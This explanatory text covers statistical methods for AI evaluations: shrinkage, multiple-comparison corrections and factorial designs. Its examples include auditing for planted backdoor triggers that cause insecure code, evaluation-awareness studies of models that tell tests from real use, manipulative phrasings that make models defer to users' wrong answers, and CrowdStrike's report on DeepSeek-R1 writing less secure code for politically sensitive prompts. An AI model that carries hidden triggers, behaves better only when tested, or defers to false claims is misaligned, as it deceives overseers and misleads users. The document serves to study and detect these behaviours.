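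*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared hierarchical Bayesian regressions with the cluster bootstrap, which also accounts for the grouping of the data, and with two methods that ignore it. On the agent benchmark, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort shifted substantially as the data changed, while the regression's were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

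This is some reason to prefer the regression when each run is expensive, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior makes them stable even if the prior is wrong. The comparison also seems to come from the developers of HiBayES, so an independent test would be useful. The bootstrap needs no prior and is easier to compute, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out. It may be enough for an evaluation with hundreds of tasks and a single trigger.

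### Trigger words as a sample from a category

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would, for example, compare people's reactions to nouns and verbs using a short list of each. They treated the people as a sample from a population, but the words as the only nouns and verbs of interest. They then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, although their statistics only supported conclusions about the words on the lists.

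The same thing can easily happen in a trigger experiment. Suppose a word's political sensitivity has no effect on how often a coding assistant misbehaves, but the rate still varies from word to word for unrelated reasons, such as an unusual spelling or an association with a certain kind of program. This variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An evaluator chooses five sensitive terms and five neutral words and collects 1,000 runs with each, and the assistant misbehaves in about 20% of runs.

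If the evaluator treats all 5,000 runs per category as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points. But the average of five sensitive terms will differ from the average of five neutral words by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(5²/5 + 5²/5) ≈ 3.2 points.

The correct standard error, which includes both sources, is about 3.3 points. Under the naive test, any difference above 1.6 points counts as significant, so when political sensitivity has no effect, the test will give a false positive about 63% of the time instead of 5%. Forster and Dickinson found errors of this size in the simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, with false positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

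More runs per word would make this worse, because they shrink the naive standard error while the differences between words remain. Using more words would help. With the same total number of runs, split into 50 words per category and 100 runs per word, the correct standard error falls from 3.3 points to 1.3. The evaluator can include the word deviations in the regression or simply average the runs for each word and compare the two sets of averages.

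The fallacy applies to questions as well as words. In the GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. The 25 language models they tested did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a regression with a random intercept for each original problem and calculating significance by resampling the problems 2,000 times.

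Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested individually. Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those 8. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small decline. But the result weakens the argument from consistency, because all the models were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to decline.

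Some researchers object that experimenters rarely choose words at random. Slides by Schuurman (2011) summarize Raaijmakers's argument that carefully matching the words in different conditions removes much of the bias. In a trigger experiment, the evaluator could pair each sensitive term with a neutral one of similar length and frequency. Matching reduces irrelevant differences between the lists, but it can't show whether other sensitive terms would have the same effect. That question remains unless the experiment includes every term in the category, as it could for the days of the week. There is no complete list of politically sensitive terms, so the evaluator should explain how they chose theirs, and preferably draw them at random from a longer list.

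### How shrinkage works

Suppose a word raises the rate of misbehavior by 10 points, with a standard error of 4. Taken alone, this result is significant, with a p-value of about 0.012. But if the evaluator tested many similar words and most had effects close to zero, the 10-point estimate is probably inflated by chance. A regression with random effects accounts for this by moving the estimate toward the average for all the words, which is called shrinkage or partial pooling.

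If the true effects of the words vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the measured effect has standard error s, the best estimate is

measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²).

With τ = 3, this is 10 × 9/(9 + 16) = 3.6 points. With τ = 6, it is 10 × 36/(36 + 16), or about 6.9 points:

| Assumption | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 10 points | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| True effects vary by 6 points | 6.9 points | 0.4 to 13.4 |
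| True effects vary by 3 points | 3.6 points | −1.1 to 8.3 |

The evaluator can estimate τ from the other words. The variance of the measured effects is roughly τ² + s², so if their standard deviation is 5 points and each has a standard error of 4, τ is about √(25 − 16) = 3. If the words' average effect is not zero, estimates shrink toward that average instead. With an average of 8 points and τ = 3, the word with a measured effect of 10 has an estimated effect of about 8.7.

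Estimates for words with fewer runs have larger standard errors and shrink more. This is useful when a search gives each word only a few runs, because the most extreme results often come from the words with the least data.

### Can shrinkage replace corrections for multiple testing?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a multilevel model can usually replace the standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Those corrections limit false positives, which can occur only if some effects are exactly zero. In social science, they say, effects are rarely exactly zero, and the more serious errors are getting the direction of an effect wrong or greatly misjudging its size. The corrections widen each estimate's interval without changing the estimate, whereas a multilevel model shrinks the estimates toward each other, most strongly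 when the data show little real variation.

They illustrate this with simulations based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Comparing every pair of schools without correction produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical analysis found a significant difference in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

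The same reasoning applies to the earlier search over 200 words that had no effect, where the largest gap was about 24 points. The measured effects would vary about as much as expected from sampling noise alone, so the estimate of τ would be close to zero. Even if the estimate were 2 points by chance, the 24-point gap would shrink to 1.2 points.

Luettgau and colleagues likewise say that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the parameters in one regression. But estimating them together doesn't remove the need for correction, because only the random effects shrink toward their common average. A regression with twelve separate fixed effects and flat priors still gives twelve chances of a false positive. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used random intercepts for prompts but also corrected its main tests, which was sensible because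 the effects it tested were fixed.

Shrinkage also adjusts only the comparisons included in the regression. Gelman (2017) advises analysts to include all of them rather than a selected few. If an evaluator tries five definitions of misbehavior and reports the one with the clearest result, shrinkage between words won't account for the other four. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes his later remark on the irony of having written the paper: "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

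The method also depends on the prior. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) simulated a million comparisons in which the true effects were typically half as large as the standard error. Ordinary intervals excluded zero 7.4% of the time, and the estimates in those cases averaged more than four times the true effects. Bayesian intervals excluded zero in only 62 of the million comparisons, and those estimates were about the right size. But Gelman drew the true effects from the same normal distribution he used as the prior, and he notes that the guarantee holds only when the prior is correct.

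A normal distribution poorly describes the effects of different words on a model with a single planted trigger. Suppose a developer has trained a model to write insecure code after one secret word. An auditor tests that word and 199 others that have no effect, estimating each word's effect with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The secret word raises the rate of insecure code by 40 percentage points.

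This one word adds 40²/200 = 8 to the variance of the measured effects, so the regression typically estimates τ² as about 8. It then shrinks the 40-point effect to

40 × 8/(8 + 64) ≈ 4.4 points,

with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 9.7. The auditor would miss the trigger. A simple Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would detect it easily, with a corrected p-value of about 0.0001.

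Gelman and colleagues accept that effects of exactly zero can be plausible in genetics, where a few genes may matter among thousands that don't. A search for a planted trigger is much more like the genetics case than like a comparison of schools. They also require that the analyst have no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. If the auditor already suspects certain words, the regression should treat them as a separate group.

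A mixture prior fits the planted trigger better. For example, the auditor might assume that each word has a 1 in 200 chance of being a trigger, that triggers have effects with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that all other words have no effect. The regression then compares how well the two explanations fit each result. A 23-point gap, about the largest that chance would typically produce among 200 words, has only a 6% probability of being real:

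| Prior | Estimate for a measured effect of 40 points | Estimate for a measured effect of 23 points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, τ² = 8 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Mixture | 37 points | 1.2 points |

Heavy-tailed priors work in a similar way without dividing words into two types. They assume that most effects are small but that very large ones are much more common than a normal distribution allows. The horseshoe prior, for example, gives each word its own scale. According to *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017), it strongly shrinks small effects and leaves large ones almost unchanged. *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015) proposes a version for data in which real effects are especially rare, and reports that in simulations it separates them from noise more clearly.

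With a mixture prior, the two sides of the dispute are closer than they appear, because assuming that 1 word in 200 is a trigger has much the same effect as multiplying the p-value by 200. If the auditor searched 2,000 words and still expected only one trigger, the prior odds for each word would fall tenfold, and the evidence would have to be ten times stronger for the same conclusion. Because the correction is part of the prior, the auditor has to defend the assumed number of triggers. A Bonferroni correction doesn't require that assumption, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the effect's size.

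### Estimating variation from three to five words

All these methods require some estimate of how much effects vary between words, and a handful of words provides very little information about this. Suppose an evaluator measures the effects of five words with negligible sampling noise and finds a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 14 points. With 50 words, it would run from about 4.2 to 6.2 points. Three to five words are also too few to show whether the distribution has heavy tails.

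The estimated variance can also be zero even when the true effects differ. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* describes this risk for fewer than five groups. Suppose four words have true effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, each measured with a standard error of 4. In about 41% of such experiments, the measured effects will vary no more than expected from sampling noise alone, and the usual estimate of τ will be zero. The regression then shrinks every word's effect to the same average and makes the standard error for the category too small, which brings back Clark's fallacy. With 50 words, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

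Researchers disagree about how many groups are enough. *Fixed or random?* cites rules of thumb of five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, but found no systematic analysis behind them. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found in simulations that having few groups did little harm to estimates of the average effect, even though the variance between groups was hard to estimate. This result is less reassuring for a claim about a category of words, because the uncertainty of the category's average depends directly on how much the effect varies between words.

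A Bayesian prior can keep the estimated variance between trigger words from falling to zero, but with so few words the prior may largely determine the estimate. In their first test, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the variation between only two domains, coding and reasoning. Their prior gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains was below about 0.2 in log-odds, but the two domains differed by about 1.8. The prior did not distort the separate domain scores much because each domain had thousands of questions. With only 20 runs for each of four trigger words, a prior this narrow could hide a large difference between the words.

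An evaluator who has only three to five words can report each word's effect separately, corrected for the number of words tested, and make no claim about the category. For a rough claim about the category, they can treat each word's average effect as one observation and use a t-test. With four words, the 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, because the variance is poorly known. If they fit a hierarchical regression, they should repeat it with wider and narrower priors and report how much the result changes.

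## Combining prompt features in factorial and fractional designs

Two prompts often differ in several ways at once. An exam question differs from a casual request in both layout and purpose, so a model that responds differently to the two may be reacting to either. A factorial design separates the effects of these features, or factors, by testing them in combination. Each factor has two or more levels, such as present and absent, and each combination of levels is a cell. Two factors with two levels each give four cells, and five such factors give 2⁵ = 32.

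### Format and purpose in tests of evaluation awareness

A model is evaluation-aware if it can tell a test from ordinary use, which would allow it to behave better during tests. Researchers often look for this ability with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) to separate benchmark questions from casual chats. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so an accurate probe may be detecting only the format.

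Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with purpose in a 2 × 2 design. The usual comparison covers two of the four cells, test questions in benchmark format and real requests in casual format. Devbunova filled the other two with opening lines from MuTual, a collection of dialogues for testing reasoning, and with real requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and classified this share of each cell as tests:

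| Training data for the probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, benchmark format | Real use, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The main effect of a factor is the average of the cells at one level minus the average of the cells at the other. For the first probe, the main effects are

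format: (98.8 + 94.5)/2 − (0.0 + 0.0)/2 ≈ 97 points

purpose: (98.8 + 0.0)/2 − (94.5 + 0.0)/2 ≈ 2 points.

The first probe had learned almost nothing but format. For the second probe, the main effect of format is about 3 points and the main effect of purpose is about 96 points.

The interaction is the effect of purpose in benchmark format minus its effect in casual format. For the first probe, this is (98.8 − 94.5) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 4.3 points. Many textbooks define the interaction as half this difference.

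The second probe's success doesn't prove that the model represents purpose. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize MuTual's dialogues rather than tests in general. Some rewritten requests also accidentally contained answers, and until Devbunova removed these, the first probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

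In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to a range of open models and scored the models' own classifications instead of their activations. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real request, so guessing would give 0.5. The best of 32 runs reached 0.622, which is too high to be luck with 5,733 prompts. But Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, fell to 0.508 on these prompts, so it had probably relied on the transcripts' format.

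Internal signals were more robust. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under oversight. This lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98. Some evidence also suggests that larger models depend less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to explain their classifications. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% for the largest models, at around 12 billion. These stated reasons may not be the models' real ones.

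Probe results also depend on the prompts used to build the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the choice of prompts alone can determine whether evaluation awareness appears to rise or fall with model size. Two published studies had reached opposite conclusions about this trend, and the paper reproduced both with a single design.

None of the 2 × 2 experiments measured whether a test's purpose changes how a model behaves. Devbunova measured internal signals, and Nayan and colleagues measured whether models could label the prompts. In a separate test of behavior, Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests telling models that a grader would assess the response. This lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but the experiment did not cross the sentence with format.

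### Four manipulative phrasings and two system goals

A larger factorial did measure behavior. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a 2 × 2⁴ design with 32 cells. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could include any combination of four phrasings:

- directive control, which demands obedience
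- personal derogation, which suggests that a disappointing answer would prove the model less capable than people claim
- conditional approval, which makes trust and continued use depend on the answer
- reality denial, which tells the model to accept the user's account of reality and ignore outside facts.

An and colleagues tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They measured accuracy and whether the model deferred to the user by accepting a wrong answer the user had suggested. Another language model judged deference.

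To find the main effect of reality denial, you average the 16 cells that contain it and subtract the average of the 16 that don't. The other four factors are balanced across the two groups, so their main effects cancel. An and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, using standard errors that allow for repeated answers to the same question. They coded each factor as −1 or +1, so adding a phrasing changes the log-odds by twice its coefficient. Converted to odds, the main effects on deference are:

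| Model | Satisfaction goal | Directive control | Personal derogation | Conditional approval | Reality denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | × 9.7 | × 6.7 | × 3.3 | × 6.9 | × 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.2 | × 0.55 | × 0.91 | × 0.62 | × 1.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | × 2.0 | × 0.58 | × 0.73 | × 2.1 | × 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | × 5.0 | × 1.8 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | × 5.5 | × 1.8 | × 0.88 | × 0.88 | × 3.4 |
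| Qwen3-8B | × 5.1 | × 2.6 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 4.9 |

Multiplying the odds by 109 would raise a 1% deference rate to about 52%. The satisfaction goal raised deference and lowered accuracy in all six models, although its effect on Qwen3-Max's deference was not significant. Directive control raised deference in four models and lowered it in the other two, so averaging over models would have hidden much of its effect.

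Reality denial includes an explicit instruction to answer as if the user's description is correct, so a model that accepts the wrong answer may just be following that instruction. The insult and the promise of approval don't include one, which makes them better tests of sensitivity to features that shouldn't matter.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show why main effects aren't enough. The averages for deference below come from the regression coefficients and are in log-odds relative to the model's overall average. Each covers eight cells.

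| System goal | Without reality denial | With reality denial | Effect of reality denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1.23 | +0.05 | +1.28 |
| Satisfaction | +1.02 | +0.15 | −0.87 |

The main effect of reality denial is the average of the last column, about 0.21, and is not significant. The interaction is −0.87 − 1.28 = −2.15 and is highly significant. Reality denial multiplied the odds of deference by about 3.6 with the accuracy goal and cut them by more than half with the satisfaction goal. Gemini was clearly sensitive to the phrasing, but the two effects nearly canceled in the average.

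The regression included interactions between the system goal and each phrasing, but none between phrasings. It therefore can't show whether, for example, an insult matters only alongside a demand for obedience. The 32 cells are enough to estimate those interactions too.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, and each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds. Either feature alone raises the rate to 13%, and both together raise it to 53%. The effects add up in log-odds, so there's no interaction on that scale. In percentage points, though, the combined effect is more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results, and percentage points are usually more relevant to someone deciding whether a prompt is safe.

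### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Many experimenters start from a baseline and add one feature at a time. Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) say in *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis* that earlier analyses of bias benchmarks compared only one to three factors at a time.

Testing one prompt feature at a time uses runs inefficiently. With five features and 960 runs, a one-at-a-time experiment has six conditions of 160 runs, and each effect comes from comparing 160 runs with 160. A full factorial has 30 runs in each of 32 cells, and each main effect comes from comparing 480 runs with 480. The one-at-a-time experiment would need three times as many runs to match that precision.

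It also can't detect interactions. A lecture by Rocke (2025), *Fractional Factorial Designs*, includes an industrial example from the Swedish bearing manufacturer SKF. Engineers tested a new heat treatment for the inner ring and a new shape for the outer ring, along with a cage design that made little difference. The average lifetimes, in hours, were:

| | Standard shape | New shape |
|---|---|---|
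| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| New heat treatment | 21 | 106.5 |

The two changes together added 88.5 hours, but testing each alone would have shown gains of 3 and 5 hours, and the engineers might have abandoned both.

In language models, the same problem can reverse the sign of an effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. Five OpenAI models each answered 164 Python problems once per combination.

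Their formula for interactions uses what they call main effects, each measured against a prompt with no other additions. For GPT-4o mini, asking for JSON raised the share of problems solved from 73.8% to 79.3% when measured this way. But the same request lowered the share from 78.1% to 75.4% when averaged over all nine combinations of persona and urgency, which is the main effect in the usual sense. Both results are correct, but the first would mislead a developer whose prompts already contain a persona and an urgent message.

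Adding up the isolated effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency gives a prediction of

73.8 + 5.5 − 2.4 + 8.5 = 85.4%.

Adding the separate effects of format, persona and urgency in percentage points gives 85.4%, but the actual result was 73.2%. Adding them in log-odds also gives about 85%, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. Jadhav and colleagues call the 12.2-point shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes the three two-way interactions between these features.

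For GPT-4o mini, all eight combinations of three additions scored below their predictions, by 7.6 points on average. These eight shortfalls are not independent, because each prediction is the sum of three single-addition scores minus twice the same baseline score. If the baseline came out 3 points too low by chance, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. The baseline was a single run of 164 problems, and repeating it would have been an easy check. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the combinations did slightly better than predicted.

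### Running only some of the cells

The number of cells in a full factorial design doubles with each new two-level factor. A fractional factorial uses a balanced subset of those cells, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

Suppose an experimenter codes five features, A to E, as +1 when present and −1 when absent. A half-fraction keeps the 16 cells in which A × B × C × D × E = +1, which are those with one, three or five features present. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABCDE, where I is a column of +1s.

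In each of these cells, A equals B × C × D × E. A is therefore present exactly when that product is +1, so the measured effect of A is the sum of A's main effect and the four-way interaction BCDE. The design cannot separate these two effects, which are called aliases. Likewise, the two-way interaction AB is an alias of the three-way interaction CDE.

The resolution of a design, usually written as a Roman numeral, is the number of letters in the shortest product that always equals +1 or −1. The half-fraction has resolution V. Its main effects and two-way interactions are not aliased with one another, so an experimenter can estimate all 15 of them if the higher-order interactions are negligible.

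A quarter-fraction has only eight cells. Rocke describes one in which D = BC and E = ABC. Multiplying these rules together gives I = BCD = ABCE = ADE, so the design has resolution III. Each main effect now has at least one two-way interaction as an alias:

| Main effect | Two-way aliases |
|---|---|
| A | DE |
| B | CD |
| C | BD |
| D | BC, AE |
| E | AD |

The usual comparison of benchmark questions with casual chats is an even more extreme fraction. It includes only two of the four cells in the 2 × 2 design of format and purpose, so the two factors are aliased and no analysis of those cells could separate their effects.

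A fractional design often saves little work with prompts, because software can assemble 32 of them almost as easily as 16. With a fixed budget of 960 runs, the experimenter could put 60 in each cell of the half-fraction or 30 in each cell of the full design, and the main effects would be equally precise. The full design has no aliases, so it's usually the better choice for five features. A fraction makes more sense when there are many features or when each cell adds work, for instance because people must write and check every prompt.

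With ten features, the full design has 1,024 cells. An alternative is to choose each run's features at random. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, show that including each feature with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. Random selection can produce any combination of features, although many combinations will have no runs in a small experiment.

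### Triggers that need several features

Some triggers may be conjunctive, meaning they work only when several features appear together. For example, a developer could plant a trigger that needs both a certain name and a certain date, or an agent might misbehave only when it has a motive, an opportunity and no sign of monitoring. Estimating main effects is a poor way to find such triggers.

Suppose a trigger needs k features, and the full combination raises the rate of misbehavior by 40 points. Among the cells that contain one of these features, the other k − 1 are all present in only 1/2^(k−1) of the cells. Among the cells without that feature, the trigger never fires. Each feature's main effect is therefore

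full effect / 2^(k−1).

A more general formula by Shyamal and colleagues gives the same result. Each added requirement halves the main effect and so roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it:

| Features required | Share of cells that fire | Main effect of each feature | Relative number of runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 40 points | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20 points | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 10 points | 16 |
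| 4 | 1/16 | 5 points | 64 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 2.5 points | 256 |

The SKF bearing experiment is a case with k = 2. The two changes together added 88.5 hours to bearing life, but the main effect of the heat treatment was only 43 hours.

A full factorial design can still reveal the trigger if the experimenter looks at individual cells. Suppose each of the 32 cells has 20 runs, and the trigger raises the misbehavior rate from 20% to 60% only when all five features are present. Each main effect is then 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.2, so a regression with only main effects would probably miss it. But the cell with all five features would show misbehavior in about 12 of its 20 runs. At the baseline rate, the probability of 12 or more is about 1 in 10,000, or about 0.003 after a Bonferroni correction for the 32 cells.

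A fractional design may leave out the cell with all the features present. With five features, the half-fraction with I = ABCDE contains that cell, while the other half, with I = −ABCDE, contains only the cells with zero, two or four features. The second half is attractive because it includes the baseline, but a trigger that needs all five features would never fire in it, no matter how many times its cells were run.

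An experimenter who suspects a conjunctive trigger should therefore choose a fraction that includes the cell with every feature present, and add the baseline as an extra cell. If the trigger may depend on a feature being absent, as with an agent that misbehaves only when it sees no signs of monitoring, the experimenter should code that absence as the +1 level.

Smaller fractions can also implicate an innocent feature. The eight cells of Rocke's quarter-fraction contain these features:

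A fractional factorial design for five prompt features, labelled A to E and each either present or absent, can test eight of the 32 possible combinations. One such design uses prompts containing the following features: D alone; A + B; A + C; B + E; C + E; A + D + E; B + C + D; and all five.

Suppose D and E together raise misbehavior by 40 points, and A does nothing. The only two cells with both D and E also contain A. So A, D and E each have a measured effect of 20 points, and we can't tell from the data which of the three is harmless.

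### When a fraction is safe, and how to resolve an alias

A fractional design is safe when the effects aliased with the effects of interest are negligible. SAS's software manual *The FACTEX Procedure* recommends resolution V if resources allow. Resolution IV designs don't confound main effects with two-way interactions, but they do confound some two-way interactions with each other. Resolution III designs don't protect main effects from being confounded with two-way interactions.

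Industrial experimenters have a reasonable argument for ignoring high-order interactions. Rocke points out that if an outcome changes smoothly with quantities such as temperature, a simple approximation usually works over a small range, and higher-order terms tend to be small. This argument is weaker for prompt features because a word is either present or absent, so there may be no small range over which the model's response is smooth. Someone who plants a trigger can also deliberately make it depend on a combination of features. A fractional design is a sensible way to screen many ordinary phrasings for separate effects, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

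If a fraction produces a striking result, further runs can separate the effects that were aliased. A mirror-image foldover repeats the design with every feature reversed, removing those that were present and adding those that were absent. According to pyDOE's *Improving Fractional Factorial Design Resolution*, this turns a resolution III design into a resolution IV design. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful Foldover Designs*, likewise say it guarantees that two-way interactions won't bias the estimates of the main effects.

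For the quarter-fraction above, the mirror image adds these cells:

A quarter-fraction design for five prompt features, A through E, tests eight of the 32 possible combinations: A + B + C + E, C + D + E, B + D + E, A + C + D, A + B + D, B + C, A + E, and none of the features.

Now D and E appear together twice without A. Over all 16 cells, the trigger fires in two of the eight cells with A and two of the eight without it, so A's measured effect falls to zero. The effects of D and E remain at 20 points.

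If only one feature matters, the experimenter can reverse that feature alone, as *Foldover Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003) recommends when one factor is especially important. With prompts, it may be simpler to test the competing explanations directly by comparing the baseline with A alone and with D + E alone. For a half-fraction, running the other 16 cells completes the full design and removes every alias.

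Follow-up runs can introduce their own alias because they happen later. If the provider has changed the model in the meantime, the old and new cells aren't directly comparable. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, prove that when a treatment's pattern exactly matches a combination of nuisance effects, such as time or platform, two different explanations can produce identical data, and no statistical method can tell them apart. The experimenter should therefore rerun some original cells alongside the new ones and spread every feature evenly across days and tasks.

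### A half-fraction with repeated runs

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a resolution V design, although its factors are changes to how a small language model is built and trained, not features of a prompt. The five factors were an attention gate (G), an optimizer called Muon (M), extra normalization (S), a mixture of expert layers (E) and a hybrid form of attention (H). Testing every combination once would have taken 32 training runs. Sengupta instead trained the 16 configurations with I = GMSEH twice each, with different random seeds. The outcome was the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token.

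| Factor | Main effect on loss |
|---|---|
| E | −0.098 |
| M | −0.051 |
| H | −0.037 |
| S | −0.019 |
| G | +0.002 |

After correcting for all 15 comparisons, the margin of error was about 0.004, so every change except the gate reduced the loss on average. The gate also shows how testing one change at a time can mislead. Adding it alone to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, but its average effect across the tested combinations was close to zero.

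Six of the ten two-way interactions also exceeded the margin. The largest, between M and H, was 0.012 under the textbook definition, which halves the difference, so turning on one change reduced the benefit of the other by about 0.024. But MH is aliased with the three-way interaction GSE, so this interpretation is correct only if GSE is negligible. The interactions from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that the measured effect is stable but doesn't show whether MH or GSE is responsible for it.

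The repeats also made it possible to estimate noise from the data, because a single run of each configuration gives only 16 results and the regression has 16 coefficients. Sengupta first used a standard shortcut, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. Many of the effects were real, so the shortcut overestimated the noise about sixfold, and only E, M and H stood out.

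The configuration with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. The experiment didn't test whether removing the useless gate would lower the loss further, because that would leave four changes and the half-fraction includes only configurations with one, three or five.

### Limiting how many components are active

Ordinary factorial designs are awkward for prompts with many optional components, such as worked examples, reminders and requests to check the answer. With 20 components, a typical cell includes about ten of them. Long prompts can make models reason less well, so results from these prompts may not generalize well to the shorter ones people use.

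Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, develop designs in which every prompt contains exactly k of p components. The name stands for treatment cardinality constraint. Ideally, in n prompts, each component appears

n × k / p times,

and each pair of components appears together

n × k × (k − 1) / (p × (p − 1)) times.

For example, with seven components, three per prompt and seven prompts, each component should appear three times and each pair once. These prompts achieve that balance:

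ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF.

Exact balance is impossible for many combinations of n, k and p, so Xie and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a set of prompts and swaps components within them to make the counts as even as possible. They applied the method to mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B and report that their designs compare favorably with existing alternatives at identifying the components that matter.

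Keeping the number of components fixed also reduces differences in prompt length, which might otherwise look like trigger effects. But adding one component always means removing another, so the design measures each component only relative to the rest. If every component raised the misbehavior rate by 10 points, the rate would be the same in all seven prompts, and no component would appear to have an effect. Adding the baseline prompt, which has no components, would reveal the shared increase.

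The limit also restricts which conjunctive triggers the experiment can find. A trigger that needs four components will never fire when each prompt contains three. In the seven-prompt example, every pair appears exactly once, so a trigger that needs two components would fire in one prompt. Because that prompt also contains a third component, the experimenter would have to test its three pairs separately to find the one responsible. A trigger that needs three components would fire only if it were one of the seven combinations tested, out of 35 possible.

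## Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an open language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention topics that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) probably considers sensitive. A US congressman told Politico that the research showed the party would use any tool to undermine American security. CrowdStrike's headline figure comes from one of 120 comparisons with the same baseline, so on its own it's much weaker evidence than it looks.

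### The experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including databases, web development and cryptography. In the baseline, the system prompt told R1 only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. In the other configurations, CrowdStrike added a context (such as "for a financial institution"), a political phrase (such as "run by Uyghurs"), or both. These additions were irrelevant to the tasks. The 50 tasks and 121 configurations, including the baseline, produced 6,050 prompts, and CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 responses per model. It ran the raw model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

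Another language model judged each response on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also rated 85 randomly chosen responses, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of baseline runs and in 27.2% of runs for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, naming Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The company doesn't name the statistical test or give the vulnerability rates for the other configurations.

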